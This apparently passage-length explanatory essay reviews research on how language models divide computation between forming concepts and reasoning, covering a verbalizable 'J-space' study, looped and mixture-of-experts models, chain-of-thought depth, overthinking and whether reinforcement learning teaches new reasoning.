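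Some of the work that produces the J-space's contents happens outside it. In Sonnet's calculation, the 21 seems to enter the J-space already computed. Swapping the 4 or the 17 there had essentially no effect, so the first addition probably took place elsewhere. When the researchers graphed the whole calculation with J-lens vectors as nodes, most of the influence on the answer ran through the remainders. They conclude that most of the model's computation happens outside the J-space. The graph is better evidence for this than the variance, but it counts anything the lens can't identify as remainder.

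The lens misses some things. It has vectors only for single tokens, so it shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". It also can't show how concepts fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all be present without any indication of whether the model has connected the number with the legs. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. The noise in the lowest third of the model could mean that these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens can't detect what they contain.

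An experimental extension to longer phrases explained 31 per cent of the variance in Haiku 4.5. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 per cent, because the researchers first rescaled the activations so that directions with little variance counted more. But it suggests the size of the space depends partly on the vocabulary used to measure it.

### Concepts or inference?

Those who think that models rely mainly on categories can point out that the J-space is full of concepts. It contains "spider" when the prompt describes a spider without naming it, and it represents a list of animals by their shared category. When the ablation made the model's predictions generic, the model had lost a description of the context. On this view, much of the network's computation goes into finding the right description, and the remaining steps are easy.

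Those who think most of the computation goes into inference can point to how the model uses these concepts. Sentiment classification also needs categories, yet the model could still do it after the ablation, while it failed on multi-hop questions. A model seems to need the J-space most when it has to use the result of one step in the next.

The swaps also show that the model uses a single concept in many inferences. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to the ones for China. Across sixteen kinds of question, the same method worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a way that doesn't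 match the J-lens vectors for those words.

This fits Shea's account of why concepts are useful, but it doesn't show whether concept formation or reasoning takes more computation. "Spider" is the result of one process and the input to the next, and the lens doesn't measure how many operations either process took. Like Texas in the Dallas question, "spider" could be counted as part of either.

### Comments from outside

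*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, collects responses that Anthropic invited from experts. The experts include four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious: Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuroscientific theory that the study draws on. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research, but think a capacity of 25 concepts looks high because most estimates of human working memory are three or four. They suspect that many of the 25 are different words for parts of the same idea, and the experiments with lists support this.

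Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of ignition, the process by which a stimulus in the brain either enters awareness or quickly fades. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the model on blends of the input vectors for two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the depth, they settled on one country or the other. This shift was sharper in the J-space than in the rest of the activation, but it occurred in both. Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition not fully demonstrated. They also stress that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass, though they think that successive layers and tokens may partly make up for this.

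Another test they proposed gave some of the clearest evidence about flexible control. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the J-space in the lower part of the band barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when the task was to name a different country. The model apparently needs the early J-space to hold back the obvious answer. In preliminary results that Dehaene and Naccache report, removing the J-space also made it harder for the model to predict a word from a much earlier word, but not from the word just before it.

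These commentators had some involvement in the study. They discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, their suggestions led to new experiments, and the results support a theory they helped create. The strongest outside check comes from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so at least part of the result isn't specific to Claude or to Anthropic's analysis. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a proportionally smaller J-space, a less reliable one or none at all, but other researchers can investigate this using the code Anthropic has released.

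## Does adding parameters help in a different way from adding depth?

Storing a fact takes parameters, while carrying out a chain of dependent steps takes layers. If categories are stored like facts, then adding parameters without depth should mainly help concept formation, and adding depth without parameters should mainly help reasoning. Comparing a small model with a large one can't test this, because larger models usually have both wider layers and more of them. A few designs change only the parameter count or only the depth.

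| Change to the model | Parameters | Depth | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | more | same | more |
| More layers | more | more | more |
| Running the same layers several times | same | more | more |
| More experts in a mixture of experts | more | same | about the same |
| A larger lookup table | more | same | about the same |

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a transformer can hold. They invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers, and trained models from scratch on short biographies of them. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how many bits of information each fact contained. A birth city chosen from 200 takes log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and a birth date takes 16 bits. The facts about one person, excluding the name, total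 about 48 bits.

The researchers then used each model's errors to calculate how many bits it must have stored. Models trained on every fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width, so one person's details took up about 24 parameters. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored one bit per parameter.

At two bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits of knowledge, or 2 gigabytes. The parameters take up 16 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits per parameter, based partly on a 2025 estimate of 3.6, which would raise the total to as much as 4 gigabytes. But a model trained on ordinary web text probably stores much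 less useful knowledge. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and the model encountered each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth.

Models without MLPs also stored nearly two bits per parameter, so attention weights can store facts too. This is another reason not to equate the MLPs' share of the operations with the share that goes to concept formation.

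### Larger models or more text?

Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text. With 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a model with 200 million parameters can train on 5 billion tokens, and one with 400 million can train on 2.5 billion. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best balance between model size and training data depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and found the best model size at each budget for knowledge questions and for code.

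For a given compute budget, the best model for knowledge questions was larger than the best model for general text, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more text. The difference was clearest at the lower budgets. It could have come from the training text, of which 58 per cent was rich in facts and only 20 per cent contained code, so Roberts and colleagues varied these shares at the smallest budget. Adding more code increased the best model size for code, but when the two skills had equal shares of relevant text, the best model for knowledge still had more parameters. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

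The researchers used code as a stand-in for reasoning to avoid defining reasoning, and they acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may scale differently. But coding also requires recall, because programmers have to remember function names and a language's conventions. Much of any program is also routine, so a model can predict it without inferring anything. The score measured how well a model predicted a reference answer, not whether its own program would run, so a model could improve its score by getting brackets and variable names right. The study is good evidence that factual questions need more parameters than code does, but it provides little evidence about depth, because the larger models also had more layers.

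### Depth without parameters

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, with ordinary ones on three multi-step tasks. The first was to add 32 three-digit numbers. The second was to find the previous occurrence of the last letter in a string, read the letter after it, and repeat this 32 times. The third was to solve school-style maths problems written in symbols. Full depth was 12 layers for the first task, 6 for the second and 8 for the third.

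| Model | Adding numbers | Following letters | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, run once | 0.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% |
| One layer, looped to full depth | 99.6% | 99.5% | 73.2% |
| Separate layers, full depth | 100.0% | 99.6% | 73.2% |

So one layer is enough to store the procedure for adding 32 numbers, but the model has to apply it many times. The looped adder had a twelfth of the 12-layer model's parameters but performed the same number of operations. These tasks require very little knowledge, so they don't show what happens when a model also needs facts.

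Saunshi and colleagues therefore also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. They compared a 24-layer model of about a billion parameters with shallower ones, run once or looped to a depth of 24. For each type of test, they calculated how much of the gap between the shallow and the deep model the looping closed:

share = (looped − shallow) / (deep − shallow)

The results for four layers were as follows.

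| Test | 4 layers, run once | 4 layers, run six times | 24 separate layers | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory | 1.8% | 6.7% | 11.2% | 52% |
| Questions on a supplied text | 13.8% | 26.2% | 33.9% | 61% |
| Maths word problems | 9.7% | 24.8% | 29.3% | 77% |
| Tracing variables ("a = 1, d = a, d = ?") | 19.4% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 133% |

Looping helps more on tests that depend less on stored facts, as expected if inference needs depth and facts need parameters. But looping also more than tripled the score on recalling facts from memory, although it added no parameters to store them in. So some of the facts a shallow model seems to lack must be stored in it but impossible to retrieve in four layers.

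The pattern also depends on which layers the model repeats. Repeating only the middle four layers of a 12-layer model closed 94 per cent of the gap with the 24-layer model on facts and 62 per cent on maths word problems, whereas running all 12 layers twice closed 37 per cent and 282 per cent. The maths percentages are fragile because the 12-layer model without repetition was only 2.6 points behind the 24-layer one. Still, repeating the middle layers nearly matched the 24-layer model on recall with half the parameters, so recall in these models wasn't limited by storage alone.

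Looping, or running a model's layers repeatedly, doesn't increase how much the model can store. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on random facts. The models stored about two bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. Looped models did better than unlooped models with the same number of parameters on Mano, which tests manipulating knowledge rather than storing it.

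Saunshi and colleagues also got some of the benefit without reducing the number of parameters. They trained a 24-layer model with separate layers but added a penalty that made each block of four layers similar to the next. Its score on maths word problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4 per cent, and its recall of facts rose slightly. This fits Shea's idea of general procedures, because layers that have to resemble one another will tend to learn operations useful at many points in a computation.

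Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, combined looping with extra storage. Each of their model's 12 layers could repeat up to three times, and the model learned how often. The storage was banks of learned vectors, totalling about 10 million parameters, that any layer could retrieve from. They measured maths performance as the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of a correct solution, so lower is better.

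| Model | Commonsense accuracy | Maths, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| 12 layers with loops | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| 12 layers with loops and memory, best version | 51.1% | 1.616 |
| 36 separate layers | 52.3% | 1.801 |

The looped models beat a model with three times as many layers on maths but not on commonsense questions. Frey and colleagues conclude that looping helps to manipulate knowledge and memory banks help to store it. The claim about looping has better support. With two of the three starting settings they tried for the gates that control access to memory, commonsense accuracy was 47.2 and 48.1 per cent, lower than without any memory. Memory also improved the maths score, which we wouldn't expect if the two roles were cleanly separate. All these models had only about 200 million parameters.

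### What happens inside the loop

A looped model might work through a problem step by step, or it might imitate a deeper model. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task in which every intermediate result is known. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links between 16 numbered points in a ring, and the model has to name the point a given number of steps (up to 15) after a starting point. They compared a looped model that runs four layers eight times with a model of the same depth that has 32 separate layers. The looped model had 3.2 million parameters and the other had 25.7 million.

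The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the first rate tested, the looped model solved the task in all five training runs and the 32-layer model in none. At about a third of that rate, the looped model succeeded in all five and the 32-layer model in four. At a tenth, each model succeeded in one run. No model with a depth of eight or less solved the task at the first rate. So depth is necessary here, and 32 separate layers can represent a solution, but training finds one more reliably when the layers have to be identical.

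The two kinds of model also reached the answer differently. In the looped model, a simple readout could identify the points on the route in order, usually about one per round when there were enough rounds. In the 32-layer model, the readout could identify none of the points on a four-step route in the first 25 layers, then all of them between layers 26 and 30. However, the readout examined only the token just before the answer, so the lower layers may have been joining links at other tokens, as in the doubling scheme that Tian and colleagues describe.

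To test whether the looped model used these intermediate points, Sesodia and colleagues copied its state partway through one route into a run that had started elsewhere on the same ring. When they waited until after the sixth round to copy the state, the model completed the copied route every time in all three runs they tested. These results may help explain why Vompa and Tammet's proof-finding models needed many more layers than theory predicts. A network may have enough depth for a step-by-step solution but not learn one, because each layer has to learn its part of the procedure separately.

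In the ring task, all the links are in the prompt. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, studied facts that a model has to retrieve from its weights. They trained looped models on random biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people and measured how much about each fact they could read from the model after every round:

readable bits = log₂(number of possible answers) − prediction error in bits

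The maximum is 7.6 bits for one of 200 cities. Models with more facts to store needed more rounds to make them readable. In models with eight rounds, 95 per cent of the final information was available after about four rounds with 20,000 people and after nearly seven with 100,000, though the final amount was almost the same. Storing more facts can therefore make recall take more depth, although people usually think of recall as a single step.

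But the delay came from how the models learned. When the researchers trained models to give the answer after every round and fitted a separate readout to each round, nearly all the information was available after the first round in all eight configurations. Ordinary language model training doesn't reward retrieving a fact early, because it scores only the final output. This could be why a model sometimes retrieves a bridge such as Texas too late to use it.

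Massoli and colleagues also examined chains of ten retrievals in a looped model that another group had released. At one token, they took the part of the activation that identified the current entity and replaced only that part with its counterpart from another chain. When they did this in rounds two to five, the model gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 79 to 97 per cent of cases. When the other chain had reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer more than 99.5 per cent of the time. The representation therefore functions as a concept, since different inputs lead to it and later steps treat those inputs alike. The model forms it anew at each hop, in the same rounds that carry out the inference.

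### Parameters without depth

Adding experts, which are MLP blocks, to a mixture-of-experts model increases its parameters but hardly changes its depth or its operations per token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary model, although it used 8.8 per cent of its parameters for each token.

Llama 3.1 8B multiplies by every MLP weight for every token, including weights that store facts about unrelated people and places, so some of the MLPs' large share of its operations goes to keeping knowledge available rather than using it. A mixture of experts avoids most of these extra operations, while looping saves parameters but not operations. A procedure can need many operations but few parameters, unlike a stored fact, which can take up parameters but need very few operations.

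*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) concluded that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning, which is consistent with the idea that facts need storage and inference needs depth. Later results from DeepSeek and Peking University are harder to fit into that division. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues trained several 30-layer models on the same 262 billion tokens, each using 3.8 billion parameters per token. The ordinary model had 4.1 billion parameters in total, and the mixture-of-experts model had 26.7 billion. A third model also had 26.7 billion, but a large lookup table replaced some of its experts.

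| Test | Ordinary model | Mixture of experts | Experts and lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 33.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Questions about often obscure subjects (PopQA) | 15.1% | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 42.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 35.5% | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 15.2% | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Adding experts without adding depth raised the trivia score by 16 percentage points and the school maths score by 23. Gains on different tests aren't strictly comparable, and some of the maths gain could come from remembered sums or familiar types of problem. But the results count against the simplest version of the argument, that extra parameters improve recall but not reasoning. They fit the view that reasoning improves when a model has better categories to reason with, though the extra experts could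 equally have stored more procedures.

### A lookup table for familiar phrases

The lookup table, called Engram, takes over part of detokenization, the assembly of tokens into words and names, which Lad and colleagues place in the lowest layers. To show how many layers this can take, Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the first two layers represent Wales as a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 the model represents a title held by women, by layer 5 the wife of the Prince of Wales, and only at layer 6 Diana herself. The model therefore uses six layers to form the concept at run time, before doing anything with it.

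Engram replaces much of that assembly with a lookup. At two layers of the model, a fixed formula turns the last two tokens, and the last three, into row numbers in a large table. The model fetches the vectors stored in those rows and computes from them a key k and a value v. It then adds the value to the residual stream, multiplied by a gate:

gate = σ( h · k / √d )

Here h is the current residual stream and k is the key, both rescaled. Both have dimension d, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is close to 0 if the entry doesn't suit the context. For example, it could block an entry about New York for "Big Apple" in a text about fruit. The number of rows fetched doesn't depend on the table's size, so a bigger table adds no operations.

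The table helped more with reasoning than with factual questions, although one might expect the opposite. Compared with the mixture of experts of equal size, the model with Engram gained 5.0 points on the BBH reasoning tasks, but only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA. It was also better at tracing chains of variables through long texts, scoring 87.2 per cent against 77.0 in a comparison at equal loss. Cheng and colleagues explain that the early layers no longer have to assemble familiar phrases, which leaves more depth for reasoning.

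As evidence, they compared the layers of the two models on the last tokens of names. The representations in layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those around layer 12 of the mixture of experts. Taken literally, this means the table saved about seven of 30 layers. That is probably close to the best case, since a table of short phrases should handle names well. The comparison also doesn't show how the model used the layers it saved. The lookup also does some local work that attention would otherwise do, which could account for part of the improvement on long texts.

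Even so, Engram is closer to a direct test of concept formation than the comparisons with recall are. Its table mostly supplies representations of what the text refers to, and reasoning improved when it supplied them. This suggests that concept formation and reasoning compete for the same layers in an ordinary transformer. Recognising Diana also took several dependent steps, which contradicts the assumption that only reasoning needs depth.

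A table can't replace computation altogether. In smaller trials, loss was lowest when the table got 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that a token leaves unused and experts got the rest. Loss rose again when the table's share was much larger. The table can only recognise particular strings of two or three tokens, so "Princess of Wales" may have its own entry, but "the animal that spins webs" has to go through the layers.

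### Do concepts cost as much as facts?

These experiments most clearly separate random facts from repeated procedures. Random facts about people are the worst case for storage because one person's facts don't help predict another's. A concept, by contrast, is useful because it records what many cases have in common.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, each person works in the city where their employer has its headquarters. Suppose a city takes 8 bits to store. Storing one separately for each of 100,000 people would take 800,000 bits, or 400,000 parameters. Storing one for each of the 263 employers takes about 2,100 bits, or roughly a thousand parameters. A model that has grouped people by employer can then infer that Anya works in Menlo Park, because she works for Meta and Meta is in Menlo Park. Grouping people this way removes nearly all the storage, but each answer takes an extra inference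 step.

Concepts differ in how far they can be compressed in this way. "Even number" is almost entirely a rule, so a few parameters cover infinitely many cases. "Capital city" has a short definition, but no rule generates the list of about two hundred members. "Weak battery" is in between, because the mechanic can explain why a weak battery dims the headlights but may have to remember what the clicking sounds like. A small network run many times could be enough for concepts like "even number", but the others would also need storage, as facts do.

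Each concept might also take many parameters to store. In Llama 3.1 8B, a concept with an MLP neuron to itself would use 12,288 weights, 4,096 in each of three matrices. At two bits each, those weights could store the details of about 500 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Models share neurons among many features, so a concept probably takes far fewer weights than this, but none of these studies measured how many.

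Researchers could measure how many parameters concepts need by changing the biographies. They could invent categories of people and let a growing share of each person's details follow from the category, with some exceptions. If models needed only enough parameters to store the categories and the exceptions, then concepts would take few parameters to store, and most of a large model's parameters would hold particular facts. The same experiment could show how much more depth the models needed to infer each detail from the category.

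## What does reasoning in writing add?

A model that runs out of layers partway through a chain of inferences can write down what it has found and continue from there. The written token enters at the first layer, so the whole network can process it. An ordinary transformer has no other way to pass a result from its late layers back to its early ones, though looped models can add depth without writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates how much a model can compute before it has to write, by counting the simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes three successive steps, because a machine can add several pairs at the same time. By this count, one forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B contains at most 11,662 successive operations, and each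 new token allows another pass.

A written token carries far less information than the model's internal state. Llama 3.1 8B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,000, so a token can carry at most 17 bits. The residual stream at one position holds 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at the usual precision. Attention still makes much of the earlier work available at later tokens, so the model only has to write down results that its lower layers need but its higher layers produce. Writing also partly made up for the loss of the J-space in Sonnet 4.5.

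### Problems that need many steps in a row

Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and each of a thousand instructions rearranges them. Someone who writes down the new order after every instruction only has to apply one instruction at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that writing can help a transformer in the same way. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, and a width that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve if it writes out T steps.

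Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only what circuits of fixed depth can solve. If the model's numbers have fixed precision, these circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, and they provably can't track the cups through an unlimited number of instructions. If the precision can grow slowly with the length of the input, the circuits may also use gates that take a majority vote. Complexity theorists widely believe that these more powerful circuits, which form a class called TC⁰, can't track the cups either, but nobody has proved it.

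TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). Long multiplication therefore isn't inherently serial, despite its many steps, because a wide enough circuit can do it without getting deeper as the numbers get longer. A model may still need to write out the steps because it lacks the width or training hasn't produced the right circuit.

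Li and colleagues also trained transformers on three tasks that theorists expect to be serial, including rearrangements like those of the cups. Models that had to answer directly needed many layers or failed. Models that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

The proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. For a thousand instructions, 32 layers might be enough in principle, because a model could combine the rearrangements in pairs, as in Tian and colleagues' doubling scheme, and finish in ten rounds. Writing helps here partly because the model can learn an easier procedure, which is to apply one rearrangement at a time.

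### What 5,000 tokens cost

Llama 3.1 8B uses about 15 billion FLOPs per token, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning take about 75 trillion FLOPs. Comparing every token with all the earlier ones adds between 6 and 7 trillion. Reading a 200-token question takes 3 trillion. If reading counted as concept formation and reasoning as inference, inference would take about 96 per cent of the total.

But the model runs its whole network for every token it writes. To continue its own argument, it has to join pieces of words, recognise names and represent what the text is about, just as it does when reading a question. In Lad and colleagues' map, the two stages that look like concept formation take up about half the depth. If half of the layers' work on each thinking token went to concept formation, that would be 35 of the 75 trillion FLOPs. Much of the remaining work goes into choosing words, many of which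 follow almost automatically from the ones before.

Using a model can also take more computation than training it. Meta's largest Llama 3 model would have to generate some 47 trillion tokens, or 9.4 billion answers of 5,000 tokens each, to match the computation used in its training. The balance therefore depends on how much people use a model, which is unrelated to how it thinks.

### Where longer thinking stops helping

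In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a model reliably solved several problems with very long reasoning that it had rarely solved with shorter reasoning. The test used the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, with 128 answers to each and thinking budgets of up to 128,000 tokens. The model used a method called Delethink, in which it thinks in chunks and carries only a short piece of text from one to the next. With ordinary long chains of thought, accuracy levelled off at a lower level.

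On many problems the gains end much sooner. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that overthinking begins at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which is merely wasteful, from harmful overthinking, which replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

One can measure how many thinking tokens come too late to help, and how much accuracy they lose, by cutting a chain of thought off at several points and asking for the answer each time, as in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026). Suppose a model thinks for 5,000 tokens, and its accuracy peaks at 80 per cent after 3,000 tokens but falls to 76 per cent by the end. Then the last 40 per cent of the tokens came too late to help, and accuracy fell by four percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, those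 2,000 tokens would use 30 trillion FLOPs. A count of thinking tokens would include them as reasoning, although the model had already done the reasoning it needed.

### Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning?

Many models learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes successful solutions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. If this teaches new ways to reason, the trained model should be able to solve problems that the base model it started from can't solve at all.

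Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by allowing both models many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail it on any one attempt, but it has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 256. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems that it didn't train on:

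| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the score when the model had one attempt at each problem but lowered it when the model had 256. Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the base model's success, because it produced a valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it could solve. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) reports a similar "coverage wall", where training made two new problems solvable in part of the training set and none in the test set.

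A model can also learn from solutions written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, the distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to match the trained model's performance using the base model. They sorted the sentences in chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction that makes the base model reason in that way when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, they used the trained model's activations to select which direction to add.

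For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, these hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the base and trained models, while steering only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. The largest scored 95.5 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 69.5 for the base model and 97.2 for the trained one. For four distilled models, the hybrids closed only 11 per cent of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has, whereas distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also come from how they searched for the directions.

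However, knowing when to use each kind of reasoning may be a large part of reasoning. A mechanic who can perform every test but doesn't know which to do next can't find the fault. The hybrids took this knowledge from the trained model at every step, and choosing the kind of reasoning at random reduced recovery to between 20 and 28 per cent. On the two harder sets of maths problems, the hybrids of the two larger models closed only about half of the gap.

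Some of the early improvement has little to do with reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the features of a small Qwen model through training. The features that grew stronger mostly represented arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and mathematical formatting. Adding these features' directions to the base model raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, slightly above the trained model's 17.5. The score changed much less when answers in any format counted. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that this kind of training changes a model's outputs rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

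Du and colleagues saw a larger gain when they continued training for another 2,000 steps, which raised accuracy in any format from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. But they also examined 29 problems that a related model could solve only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

### Replies to the sceptics

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model may have learned something new even if its score for 256 attempts falls. Training usually samples about eight solutions per problem. If one of them is correct, the model probably solves the problem about one time in eight and is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't improve this score, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. On two difficult tests, going from five to twenty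 rounds of training raised average accuracy on a single attempt from just 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the score for 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

During the same training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. Chance could explain some of these cases. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without learning anything. The researchers got better evidence by training only on problems with no success in eight attempts. The resulting model beat the base model on difficult tests even when both had 256 attempts.

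Several other results from 2026 point the same way, though each has a weakness.

- In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained for 1,000 steps with a different objective solved three AIME problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one solved. Three problems are few.
- *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained to find and use information, which did better with two attempts than its base model with sixteen. In *PRISM* (2026), another model learned to solve coding problems that it had failed sixteen times. But a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will fail sixteen times in a row 72 per cent of the time.
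- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores for both one and 256 attempts. The training included guidance from a teacher, so some of the gain may come from distillation.
- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features whose association with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clear by the end. This counts against the view that the base model already contained everything, but not against the view that most of it was there.

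Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised the share solved in one attempt but not the share solved within 128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised the share of longer problems solved within 128 attempts by up to 42 per cent. A solution counted only if every step and the answer were right, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement.

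Reinforcement learning carried over to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, only if the model had already seen simple problems in that setting. Transfer failed when these problems made up 0.1 per cent of the earlier training data, but 1 per cent was enough. In these models, reinforcement learning could lengthen a chain of familiar operations but couldn't make up for too little exposure to the setting. Similarly, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied models playing an arithmetic game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, the models could combine familiar subtasks in arrangements they hadn't seen.

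By 2026, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Training a model on problems it can already solve mainly helps it solve them more reliably, while training on problems slightly too hard for it can extend what it solves. It is less clear how well these findings apply to the largest models, because the experiments are small. Chen and colleagues' main runs used about 7,500 problems, eight solutions per problem and twenty rounds, with at most 3,072 tokens per solution, for a total of at most 3.7 billion tokens. The largest Llama 3 model trained on roughly 15.6 trillion, judging by its size and training compute. A developer that spends a much larger share of its compute on reinforcement learning may get different results.

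### Thinking in dots

If writing helped only by adding computation, meaningless tokens should help too. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests this by replacing the chain of thought with strings of dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), transformers with suitable training did benefit from dots on problems whose parts a model can work on in parallel.

Some large models gain from such fillers without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports these results:

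| Model and task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, adding two numbers it has to recall | 21.1% | 24.1% (50 dots) |
| Kimi K2, the same task | 27.3% | 35.6% (counting to 50) |
| Kimi K2.5, systems of equations | 28.7% | 45.8% (counting to 25) |

In the last row, the model wrote the filler itself. It did so in 71 per cent of attempts, and the higher figure covers only those attempts. Fillers placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model couldn't work on a question it hadn't read.

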